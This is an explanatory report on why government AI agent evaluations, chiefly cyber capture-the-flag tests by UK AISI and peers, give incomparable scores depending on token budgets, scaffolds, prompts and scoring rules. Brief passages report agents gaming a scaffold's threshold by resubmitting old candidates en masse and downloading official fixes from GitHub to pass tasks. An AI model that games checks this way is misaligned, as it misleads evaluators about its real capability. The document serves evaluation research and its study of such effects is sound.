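# How elicitation effort and agent scaffolding make government AI evaluations hard to compare

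## What a government agent test measures, and what the tester decides

Several governments test advanced AI models to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or do other serious harm. Many of these tests concern AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again, until it finishes or something stops it. In an early account of its methods, the UK's AI Safety Institute said it was interested in agents because systems that plan further ahead, work semi-autonomously and use tools such as web browsers can act in the world, and so have more potential for harm.

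The result of an agent test is usually a success rate, such as 30% of tasks solved. This rate depends on the test setup as well as the model. Whoever runs the test decides which tools the agent gets, how long it may work, how many tries it has and what counts as success. Testers have not yet agreed on standard settings, so two institutes can test the same model on the same tasks and get different rates without either making a mistake.

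### The institutes and the Network

Britain's tester is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. The US tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The European Commission has its AI Office, and Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, France and Kenya have their own institutes or offices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, has brought these ten members together since November 2024. The UK government announced the new name and its own new role as coordinator in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes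 Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST describes CAISI's job as writing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

An institute can belong to the Network without running models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses published records to code what each member did in the Network's three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Australia ran tests in the second and third exercises. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests or variations in the third, the 2025 exercise on agents, in which the United States took no part. For Canada and Kenya, the records show translation, annotation and analysis, plus new test tasks from Kenya, but no model runs. Adan and colleagues warn that such runs may have happened without being recorded. Still, fewer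 governments seem to have their own agent scores to compare than the membership list suggests.

### One agent, one task

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security exercise in which the contestant has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a web application. A program can mark the answer by checking whether the string matches. Cybench is a set of about 40 such tasks from professional competitions. Two published set-ups for running agents on Cybench show how much the tester has to decide. One is from *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the report on the 2025 joint exercise. The other is from *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents achieve for their cost.

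Before running a test, the tester picks the tasks and builds a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds the vulnerable program and keeps the agent away from real systems. Versions of the same benchmark can differ at this stage. Seah and colleagues count 40 tasks in Cybench and used CAISI's implementation. *Beyond Success Rate* lists 39 tasks in the full set, and its experiments used the "hard" variant from Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests.

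The tester then writes the prompt, which describes what the model has to find and what it has to work with. The prompt may also give the format of the flag (often a few letters followed by braces). The tester may add a worked example or an instruction to reason step by step.

The model answers with a tool call, a short piece of text requesting an action such as listing the files in a folder. The model cannot act on the sandbox directly, so the software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness" in some sources), runs the command and returns the result. The tester chooses the scaffold and the tools it offers. In both set-ups, these included Python and bash, a command line. The tester also sets the temperature, a number that controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. The default in the joint exercise was 0.7.

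The output comes back, but scaffolds cut it off if it is too long. In the joint exercise, about 3% of bash outputs came back cut short, as did 7.4% of Python outputs with one model and 1.7% with the other. If the useful line was in the missing part, the agent has to find another way to see it.

The agent keeps making calls and receiving output, and the history grows with each round. Its length is measured in tokens, the word fragments in which language models handle text. With the standard prompt in the joint exercise, successful attempts averaged 28 messages and failed ones 133. A long attempt can outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Some scaffolds then shorten the earlier history so that the attempt can continue, which is called compaction. The tester, or whoever wrote the scaffold that the tester borrowed, decides what the shortened version keeps.

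In *Beyond Success Rate*, the agent submitted answers through a separate tool and was allowed three submissions. The marking ignored capitalization and accepted any answer that contained the flag, even with other text around it. A tester who allowed one submission and required an exact match would fail some attempts that pass under these rules.

The attempt ends when the agent has found the flag or has no submissions left, or when it has used up its token budget, the most text it may read and write in one attempt. The standard budget in the joint exercise was 2.5 million tokens. Agents there could also call a tool named give_up and quit early, which is one more thing a tester can offer or withhold. Then the whole task starts again from nothing, since a single attempt is a very small sample. Seah and colleagues report ten attempts per task. The experiments in *Beyond Success Rate* used three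 and averaged them. (Some sources call an attempt an "epoch", a "sample" or a "rollout".)

### The score as a function

All of this fits into one line:

$$S = f(M, D, A, T, P, B, k, R)$$

$S$ is the published score. $M$ is the model and $D$ the task set. The rest belongs to the tester: $A$ is the scaffold, $T$ the tools, $P$ the prompts, $B$ the token budget, $k$ the number of attempts per task and $R$ the scoring rule. Together with the sandbox, these make up the tester's pipeline. Write $\theta$ for the pipeline as a whole, and suppose that two institutes test the same model on the same tasks. Their results differ by

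$$S_1 - S_2 = f(M, D, \theta_1) - f(M, D, \theta_2)$$

and the two numbers alone give no clue to which part of $\theta$ is responsible. It could be any of them, or several at once. If the institutes used different versions of the task set, $D$ joins the suspects.

The scoring rule alone can greatly change an agent's score for the same behavior. If an agent solves a task in two of ten attempts, a tester who averages the attempts records 20% for that task, while a tester who asks whether at least one attempt succeeded records a full success. The second measure is an instance of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

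A reader also can't correct for the differences one by one, such as by subtracting five points for a generous token budget, because the effect of each setting depends on the model and the other settings. Doubling the token budget does nothing for an agent that gives up early, but it may greatly help one that was halfway through a promising attack when it reached the limit. A prompt that suits one model can confuse another.

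Even eight arguments are a simplification. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026), a guidance document for outside evaluators, also lists reasoning effort, which is how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and whether the developer's safeguards were on as settings to record. Safeguards matter because a model that refuses to attack anything will score badly on a hacking test however good it is at hacking. The guidance also treats the provider that serves the model as a setting. Providers differ in the context length they offer and in quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, so two testers who name the same model may not have tested quite the same thing. Outputs also vary from run to run even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests together, so some gap between two scores would remain even if the pipelines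 were identical.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work a tester does after a model's training to bring out what the model can do. (In a draft guideline of CAISI's the term is "performance optimisation".) The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which introduces UK AISI's internal checklist for this work, gives the main techniques:

- prompts that encourage the model to think strategically or to break a task into parts;
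- tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access;
- generating several candidate answers and choosing the best;
- a scaffold that guides the model through decisions and revisions;
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's work or debate.

The third technique resembles pass@k, but the system must choose the right answer from its own candidates without being told which one is right. Under pass@k, the scorer knows the answer and gives credit if any candidate is right.

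Fine-tuning is also on the list, and it is the most invasive technique because it alone changes the model's internal numbers, or weights. It means training the model further, for instance on worked examples of similar tasks. Testers can do it only if they have the weights or the developer gives them another way to fine-tune the model. The AI Security Institute includes the opening of a fine-tuning interface among the changes to a released system that could bring out new capabilities and are therefore reasons to test again. New agent frameworks from third parties are another such reason, and they make the old score out of date even though the model has not changed.

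Under-elicitation is testing with so little elicitation work that the score falls well below what the model could reach. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks, or how much each extra bit of effort would help. UK AISI also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. That range is too wide for any standard correction for missing effort. It also means that a tester who skips elicitation may in effect be reporting the performance of a much smaller model.

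### Two uses of a score

People want two different things from these numbers, and the two call for different tests.

A tester may want to compare results, for example to learn whether a model is better at hacking than last year's, or whether two institutes get the same result from the same model. The conditions then have to match. To compare models, the tester holds the pipeline $\theta$ fixed and changes $M$. To compare testers, both hold $M$ and $D$ fixed and check whether $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ give the same result. If the results differ, they can find out why by changing one setting at a time.

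The other is an estimate of the most a model can do, which is what a government needs when it asks whether a model could enable a serious attack. Attackers will not restrict themselves to the institute's standard scaffold. For this purpose it helps to split the pipeline into $g$, the settings that shape what the agent does (scaffold, tools, prompts, budget), and $r$, the rules for turning what it did into a score. The quantity of interest is then

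$$C(M, D) = \max_{g \in G} f(M, D, g, r)$$

where $G$ is every set-up that the attacker in question could put together. The maximum runs over $g$ only. Maximising over $r$ as well would be silly, because the most generous scoring rule passes everybody. The Network draws the same line in its guidance. Testers should always score outputs in a comparable way, but how strictly they standardise the production of those outputs depends on what they want to learn, since a prompt that works badly on a model is poor evidence of what the model could do with a good one. (The guidance leaves the special problems of agent tests to other documents, though the Network considers its practices applicable to many of them.)

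The choice of $G$ affects the result because it reflects which attackers the tester has in mind. Attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and the computing power they can pay for, and the AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to model those differences. A well-funded team can build a system of several cooperating agents, while an amateur probably uses whatever scaffold is free. The most a model can do therefore depends on the skills and resources of the person using it, so two institutes with different attackers in mind will arrive at different ceilings even if they agree about the model.

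The two uses can rank models in opposite orders. In an invented example, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 40% in a shared scaffold built with X in mind. After separate elicitation work on each, X reaches 55% and Y reaches 70%. Anyone planning to use the shared scaffold should prefer X, but a security agency should worry more about Y because it can reach the higher score, which the like-for-like test did not show.

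According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, Network members agree that a test's objective should determine whether it measures best-case performance or performance in expected real-world use. A company considering a customer-service agent, for example, wants to know how the agent will perform in real-world use. Testing that requires a realistic set-up, which may be neither the standard one nor the strongest.

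Of these designs, the search for a ceiling is the hardest to finish. The result can be too high if the tester repeatedly adjusts prompts on the tasks that produce the final score, because the prompts end up fitting those tasks and little else. The Network therefore tells evaluators to tune on one set of items and report results on another. More often, the result is too low. Apart from noise, each set-up gives a value of $f$ at or below $C$, and even if ten scaffolds bring no improvement, an eleventh might. Testers stop when the time or the money runs out. The Network's guidance calls it an open research question whether a cheaper version of an evaluation can still count as good practice.

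## Token budgets: how a limit on compute changes the score

Every agent test needs a stopping point, because an agent that can't solve a task may keep trying indefinitely. The usual stopping point is the token budget, written $B$ in the formula above. Some testers limit turns (one turn is one round of the loop), hours or dollars instead. Each of these limits caps compute, the computing work the model does during an attempt.

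A token budget is smaller than it sounds. The model reads its history again at every turn, and a budget for total tokens counts that text every time. If each turn adds $\ell$ tokens to the history, $n$ turns use roughly

$$\ell + 2\ell + \dots + n\ell \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell\, n^2$$

tokens, so doubling the budget buys only about 1.4 times as many turns (until compaction keeps the history from growing further). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, converted the turn limits used on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, into tokens. Fifty turns came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million, so five times the turns took 34 times the tokens. Some published limits also count only the text the model writes and leave out what it reads. "One million tokens" can therefore mean a much longer attempt in one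 report than in another.

### Why a cap hits long tasks first

Tasks that take people longer generally take agents more tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, puts numbers on this. For each task, UK AISI took the cheapest successful run by any agent in its data and plotted the tokens used against the time a skilled person would need. The plot covers 78 of UK AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents. Across both sets the points roughly follow a power law:

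$$N_{\min} \approx c\,h^{\,b}, \qquad b \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

Here $h$ is the human time, $N_{\min}$ is the fewest tokens that sufficed, and $c$ is a constant. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if $b = 1$, and about 1.6 times as many if $b = 0.7$.

UK AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These are very loose. If token use scales with task length by an exponent of 1 or less, an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so it would reach millions only if the one-minute task already used tens of thousands.

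Turning the formula round gives the longest task that any agent could finish within a budget:

$$h_{\max} = (B/c)^{1/b}$$

A capable agent has enough tokens for a full attempt only at tasks shorter than $h_{\max}$. On longer tasks it runs out even if it makes no mistakes, and the tester records a failure that looks just like a failure of skill. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens multiplies $h_{\max}$ by 20 if $b = 1$ and by about 72 if $b = 0.7$. Measured scores improve by less, because many long tasks are also beyond the model's skill.

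The law is a rough guide. UK AISI acknowledges that the data scatter widely around it and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The plot also omits tasks that no agent solved, so the tasks that need the most tokens are missing, which could make the slope look shallower than it is.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) offers some support from mathematics. It compared the tokens used per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers, on problems that models already solved fairly reliably. Most of the fitted exponents relating tokens to human time were below 1, including those of the strongest models, although the study started from a prediction that the exponent would exceed 1. The study measured average tokens per success, whereas UK AISI used the run with the fewest tokens, but both results indicate that token needs grow no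 faster than human time.

A large budget for a long task therefore doesn't give the model an unfair advantage. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why token use is rising. Models now take on larger tasks, and they may also cost more relative to a person doing the same task. A fixed token cap penalises models in both cases.

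### The March 2026 study

For years testers could ignore the token limit. Models lost track of their own progress, recovered badly from errors and stopped improving early, so a bigger budget mostly just raised the cost of testing. The Network's 2025 joint exercise also found no clear effect of the token limit. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that this seems to have changed for hacking tasks with the models of November 2025.

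UK AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private cyber tests on models released before and during that month. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and used something similar. The recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. Older models also gained, but less. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as unsolved.

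The results also had a simple shape. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to UK AISI's success rate:

$$S(B) \approx S(B_0) + g \log_2 (B/B_0)$$

where $g$ is the gain per doubling. The gains stay level while their price doubles. Going from 1 million to 2 million tokens costs an extra million per attempt, and going from 25 million to 50 million costs an extra 25 million for the same improvement. The formula can only hold over part of the range, of course, because no success rate goes past 100%.

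Single runs were still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few tasks near $100. Most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

UK AISI lists three limitations of the study. All the tasks were cyber tasks. The study could not measure how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold, although a comparison of models in the same type of scaffold suggests that the model matters. The samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate the rates precisely, so the curves and their plateaus could change with more data.

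### What two testers would report

UK AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, which is $\log_2 25 \approx 4.6$ doublings. The score rises by 25 percentage points, an average of about 5.4 points per doubling.

Suppose institutes A and B test this model on the same tasks with the same scaffold. A stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, about a third of a doubling above 2 million, and reports a score of 6.7%. B stops at 50 million and reports 30%. If their governments had agreed to treat any score above 20% as a concern, only B's result would raise one.

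The two testers are not in equal positions, because B can work out A's number but A can't work out B's. B's logs show when each success came, so B can count every success after 2.5 million tokens as a failure and arrive at 6.7%. Doing this at every possible cap gives a capability curve, the success rate drawn against the compute the agent was allowed. McFadyen and colleagues define it as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

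where $N$ is the number of attempts, $s_i$ the final score of attempt $i$ and $\kappa_i$ the tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. One set of long runs thus gives the score at every shorter cap, provided the agent would have behaved the same way under the shorter cap. An agent that knows its budget might hurry, and then the curve is only an approximation.

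UK AISI used this method to measure how the token budget affects time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. UK AISI estimates it by fitting a curve of success against task length, counting any success that came after the token cap as a failure. Moving to the larger cap raises the best models' horizon on UK AISI's cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

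| | Tester A, 2.5M tokens | Tester B, 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the worked example | 6.7% | 30% |
| 80% cyber horizon of one recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| 80% cyber horizon at the frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| Time for the frontier horizon to double | 67–91 days | 40–50 days |

The last row comes from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, a press account of UK AISI's chart. UK AISI itself says that for models of the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Its earlier and better-known figure, a doubling every 4.7 months, covers a longer period beginning in late 2024 and was measured with the smaller cap. The 60% is a rough number because a single year has few frontier models to fit a line through. But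 a steeper trend at the larger cap makes sense. If newer models use extra tokens better, a small cap hides more of what each new generation can do, and A will see slower progress than B even if neither changes anything.

Readers cannot correct most published results for the effect of token limits. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, including developers' own documents and public leaderboards, that report scores on five well-known benchmarks, and 42 of the sources gave no token limit.

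### Beyond hacking tasks

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, also tested whether the March result holds in other fields. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They then added UK AISI's earlier data from two cyber benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Only two models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, were run on all seven.

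In the new runs, all models used the same plain scaffold with compaction, and each made five attempts per task under each of two conditions. In the first, the agent learned after each submission whether its answer was right, and in the second it learned only that the answer had been saved. Agents could resubmit almost without limit, but the software stopped an attempt once the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

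The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget went from the top of the usual published range to the study's cap.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's cap | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | software repair | 16M | 30M | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | command-line work | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1M | 10M | 11.7 |
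| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | medical advice | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 |

The two large gains vary widely between models, with a reported spread almost as large as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The gain from a bigger budget also depends on whether the tester tells the agent if its answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

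HealthBench is the clearest exception. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. UK AISI's explanation is that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit, and it can't check a medical answer this way. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, saying the flat curve could also come from the scaffold, the automatic grader or gaps in what the models know.

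UK AISI's blog post and the paper report different gains on the software benchmarks because they start from different token budgets. The post reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%. The paper reports gains of about one point or less, but it starts from the top of the range that testers already use, which is 7.3 million tokens on one benchmark and 16 million on the other. Most of the gain occurs before that point, so a tester who caps software tasks at 1 million tokens will still get much lower scores.

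A cumulative curve also favours large budgets, because it can never fall. On the five new benchmarks, an agent that submits a right answer keeps the credit even if it later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the no-feedback runs, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The problem is smaller for capture-the-flag tasks, because an agent can usually tell when it has found the flag.

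Two testers with the same token budget can also get different scores if one spends it on a single long attempt and the other divides it among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each got a tenth of the tokens, counting a success if any of the ten succeeded. The ten short attempts scored higher once the total reached roughly 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and roughly 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, they needed at least 23 million tokens to do so, because an agent repairing software needs a long run to make progress.

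### Where the steady gain comes from

In July 2026 UK AISI announced a second paper, on decomposing these curves. This appears to be *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, which argues that the smooth overall curve combines much sharper curves for individual tasks. Successes on a single task cluster around a particular number of tokens (on a logarithmic scale), so the task's curve stays near zero, climbs over a fairly narrow range and then levels off.

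A benchmark score is the average of many such curves. If the points at which they climb are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget lets the agent solve about as many new tasks as the last doubling did, and the average rises in a straight line on that scale. The power law may explain this spread, because a benchmark with tasks lasting minutes, hours and days has token requirements spread over a similar range. The gain per doubling therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. Scores on a suite with few long tasks will flatten early for any good agent.

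Runs with small token budgets can help testers find out which of two models is stronger. The full evaluation in the study takes five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens per model. Jorgensen and colleagues found that statistical fits to 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were already enough to distinguish successive model generations. Such runs are much less useful for predicting the most a model can do with a large budget, because the same study found that new models become able to do new tasks, and that these are hard to predict.

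### Choosing a budget

The most direct method is to raise the budget until the score stops rising. In practice the tester needs a rule for "stops", and McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling before the cap:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{S(\text{cap}) - S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

This measure is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a gain below 1 counts as weak growth. The model in the worked example gains 5.4 points per doubling, or about 18 per tenfold increase, so it is far from a plateau. By this rule, all ten models tested on UK AISI's capture-the-flag suite were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even the larger of the two caps in the example is too low to show the highest score a model can reach.

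The rule is sensitive to chance, however, because a single attempt can determine whether a model counts as "still improving". The suite has 71 tasks with five attempts each, or 355 attempts per model. One success in the second half of the budget produces a slope of 0.94, just under the threshold, and two produce 1.9. McFadyen and colleagues call the threshold a descriptive convention, and it would make a poor pass mark. A flat curve can also mislead, since a time or turn limit can flatten it even when the model could still improve without that limit.

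Irregular proposed another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, so the figure is very high. It falls as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to attempts that will fail anyway. UK AISI suggests setting the budget where cost per success is lowest, and both organisations saw the expected dip on their difficult tasks.

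The low point in cost per success shows the most economical way to use the model, but not the most the model can do, because the success rate is normally still rising there. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 100 attempts capped at 10 million tokens cost $400 and produce 20 successes, or $20 each. With a cap of 50 million, they cost $1,000 and produce 28 successes, or about $36 each. The extra eight successes cost $75 each, which a serious attacker would gladly pay.

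METR (2026), in a note on metrics of model ability, plots an agent's score against spending, alongside the same curve for people, and expects the agent's curve to flatten sooner on most of today's tasks. In a separate note, METR (2026) defines the expenditure horizon as the amount of money at which humans and AI make the same progress. Beyond that amount, paying a person makes more sense, so a tester has a reason to stop raising the agent's budget. But the method requires an estimate of what human effort would achieve, which may be harder to get than the agent's curve for an attack on a computer network.

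UK AISI plans to define "minimum informative budgets". It would raise the budget until further increases no longer let the model solve harder tasks, and treat results from smaller budgets as uninformative about the model's limits. If several institutes adopted such budgets, they would at least agree on when a low score is evidence of a model's limits. None of the posts listed on UK AISI's blog in autumn 2026 announces a figure. Any figure would need regular revision, because each new generation of models seems able to use a larger budget.

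### Evidence against ever larger budgets

UK AISI noted in March 2026 that METR's results suggest performance on some software engineering tasks may not keep improving at high token budgets. The small gains on SWE-Bench Pro also suggest this. A tester who caps every task at 50 million tokens because cyber tasks need that many may be wasting most of the money.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance levels off at some number of tokens for models of every release period. The largest useful budget has grown over time, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend, which counts against the idea that each generation gets more out of every extra token. This result and UK AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets can both hold if newer models' curves start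 higher and keep rising over more tokens without being steeper.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured the quality of four agent systems' solutions on four benchmarks, using the Elo scale from chess and budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Solutions improved over the whole range, but more and more slowly. The study compared the systems with an agent that starts afresh many times and keeps its best result. Ten times as many fresh starts improve that agent's best result by exactly 400 Elo points, which means it wins ten comparisons for every one it loses. In the pooled results, all four systems gained less than that from a tenfold increase in tokens at the largest budgets. Using the extra tokens for fresh starts would therefore have worked better than longer attempts, provided someone could pick out the best result.

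*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says that safety institutes and academic groups now run out of budget before they run into technical limits. Its main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs. Running each one eight times for reliability would cost about $320,000. Spending more does not reliably raise scores. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 reached 40% accuracy, while another that cost $171 reached 42%. The two agents used different models and scaffolds, so the comparison shows how much a good set-up can save, but not how either agent would have scored with a larger budget.

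Repeated runs are still affordable for cyber tests. At UK AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model. But some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to UK AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which introduces a free tool called optstop. The tool stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It calls for more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a rare success may be exactly what a dangerous-capability test is meant to find. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. The benchmarks that UK AISI names from those trials are question sets and a writing test, so the savings on long agent tasks may be different. The tool also reduces only the number of repeats, not the length of each attempt, so a tester can use the savings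 to raise the token cap but still has to decide how high it should be.

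## Scaffolds, tools and prompts: how the software around the model changes the score

A large token budget helps only if the scaffold lets the model use it well. An agent that loses its notes halfway through an attack, or never sees the useful part of a command's output, may use 50 million tokens and get no further than it would have with 2 million. The scaffold ($A$ in the formula) usually comes with its own tools ($T$) and prompts ($P$), so a tester who swaps scaffolds tends to change those as well.

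### The parts of a scaffold and how they fail

The system prompt is the text that the scaffold puts before every task, and a single sentence in it can lower a score. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, then gave no answer even when they had found the information they needed. Only the transcript, the full record of the attempt, distinguishes this from a failure to find the information.

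Long prompts also use up the token budget. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the fixed text (the system prompt and tool descriptions) that three coding scaffolds send at every step. Anthropic's Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens, OpenCode 7,000, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, 800. If the budget counts everything the model reads, Claude Code's fixed text would use about 1.7 million tokens over 100 steps, or two-thirds of the standard budget in the 2025 joint exercise, while mini-SWE-agent's would use 80,000. Two testers who set the same token budget can therefore leave the model with very different numbers of tokens for the task itself.

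Tool definitions describe what each tool does and how the model should request it. If they don't match what the provider's interface accepts, calls fail. OpenAI once removed one argument from its interface for two models, which broke several scaffolds that Kapoor and colleagues were using. Crashes like that are easy to notice, but scaffolds can also fail silently, and the tester then sees what looks like an ordinary low score. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

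Missing tools matter less than one might expect, at least for strong models. Liu and Han took the file-editing tools out of Claude Code, and in a separate run the command line, and Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal score on 45 hard software repairs. On harder work, good tools do help. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added four file tools to mini-SWE-agent and tested it on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program from scratch. Scores rose by 4.6 points for one model and 3.5 for another. (The 2025 joint exercise also removed tools and prompts, with government testers in charge.)

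When a scaffold truncates tool output, the agent can look as if it missed something obvious. A scaffold can avoid this by saving the full output to a file and showing the agent a preview with the file's location. Hu and colleagues built this in but tested it only together with compaction, so they have no separate figure for its effect.

Cutting off the model's own text more clearly lowers its score. When the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit on the length of one response, Claude Code asked it to continue and OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way and 33 of them failed. The model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, but the pass rates alone don't show why. Liu and Han then reran 73 affected tasks, twice with the original limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with the higher limit, which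 supports their explanation that the cutoffs lowered the score, though chance could also produce a difference of that size ($p = 0.076$).

An agent can run out of context or lose information through compaction. mini-SWE-agent keeps the entire history and stops when the context window is full, which ended 11 of 45 attempts in one of Liu and Han's runs. Most of these were on tasks that the same model also failed in the other scaffolds, so the overflow probably prevented few successes, and the log records it. Bad compaction is much harder to spot, because the agent continues without some requirement it read earlier and hands in work that looks careless. For Hu and colleagues' two models on ProgramBench, compaction cut the number of tokens read by 54% and 77% and lowered scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, respectively.

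Rules on retrying and giving up determine how long the agent keeps going. An agent that quits early gets the same zero as one that could never have solved the task, although its unused budget is a clue. Forbidding the agent to stop works badly. In a 2026 experiment on optimisation tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn a hidden judge's preferences from a limited number of ratings. One scaffold withheld the final evaluation until the agent had used 95% of its ratings, and the agents reached that threshold by resubmitting old candidates in very large batches. Another scaffold answered every submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually said it had nothing left to try, typically with more than half of its ratings unused.

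Two gentler changes did better. Compaction every 40,000 tokens raised scores, and so did a handoff, in which a fresh agent takes over after each submission with the old one's files and a summary. Combining the handoff with a prompt saying that high scores were possible roughly doubled the score at every budget. All the tasks were of one kind, so the doubling may not carry over to hacking. Compaction raised scores here but lowered them on ProgramBench, perhaps because writing a program requires remembering many exact requirements, while a search for new ideas benefits from a clean start.

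The last part of a scaffold is the submission check, which many scaffolds lack. According to Hugging Face, when agents failed tasks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their final answers broke an explicit instruction more than 60% of the time. Some of those answers may have been right apart from their format, and a submission check could have sent them back for correction. Such a failure shows a weakness in following instructions, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could help an attacker, who can read an answer in any format.

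Scaffold faults can also raise scores. Kapoor and colleagues discarded their results from one customer-service scaffold because test data had leaked into it. Liu and Han discarded their early runs, in which agents had web access, after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

### Comparing whole scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran one of the more careful comparisons, with predictions registered in advance. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 139 questions from its two easier levels, with three attempts per question in each of three scaffolds:

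- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting;
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the same model plays three roles and the rater can send work back;
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh conversation.

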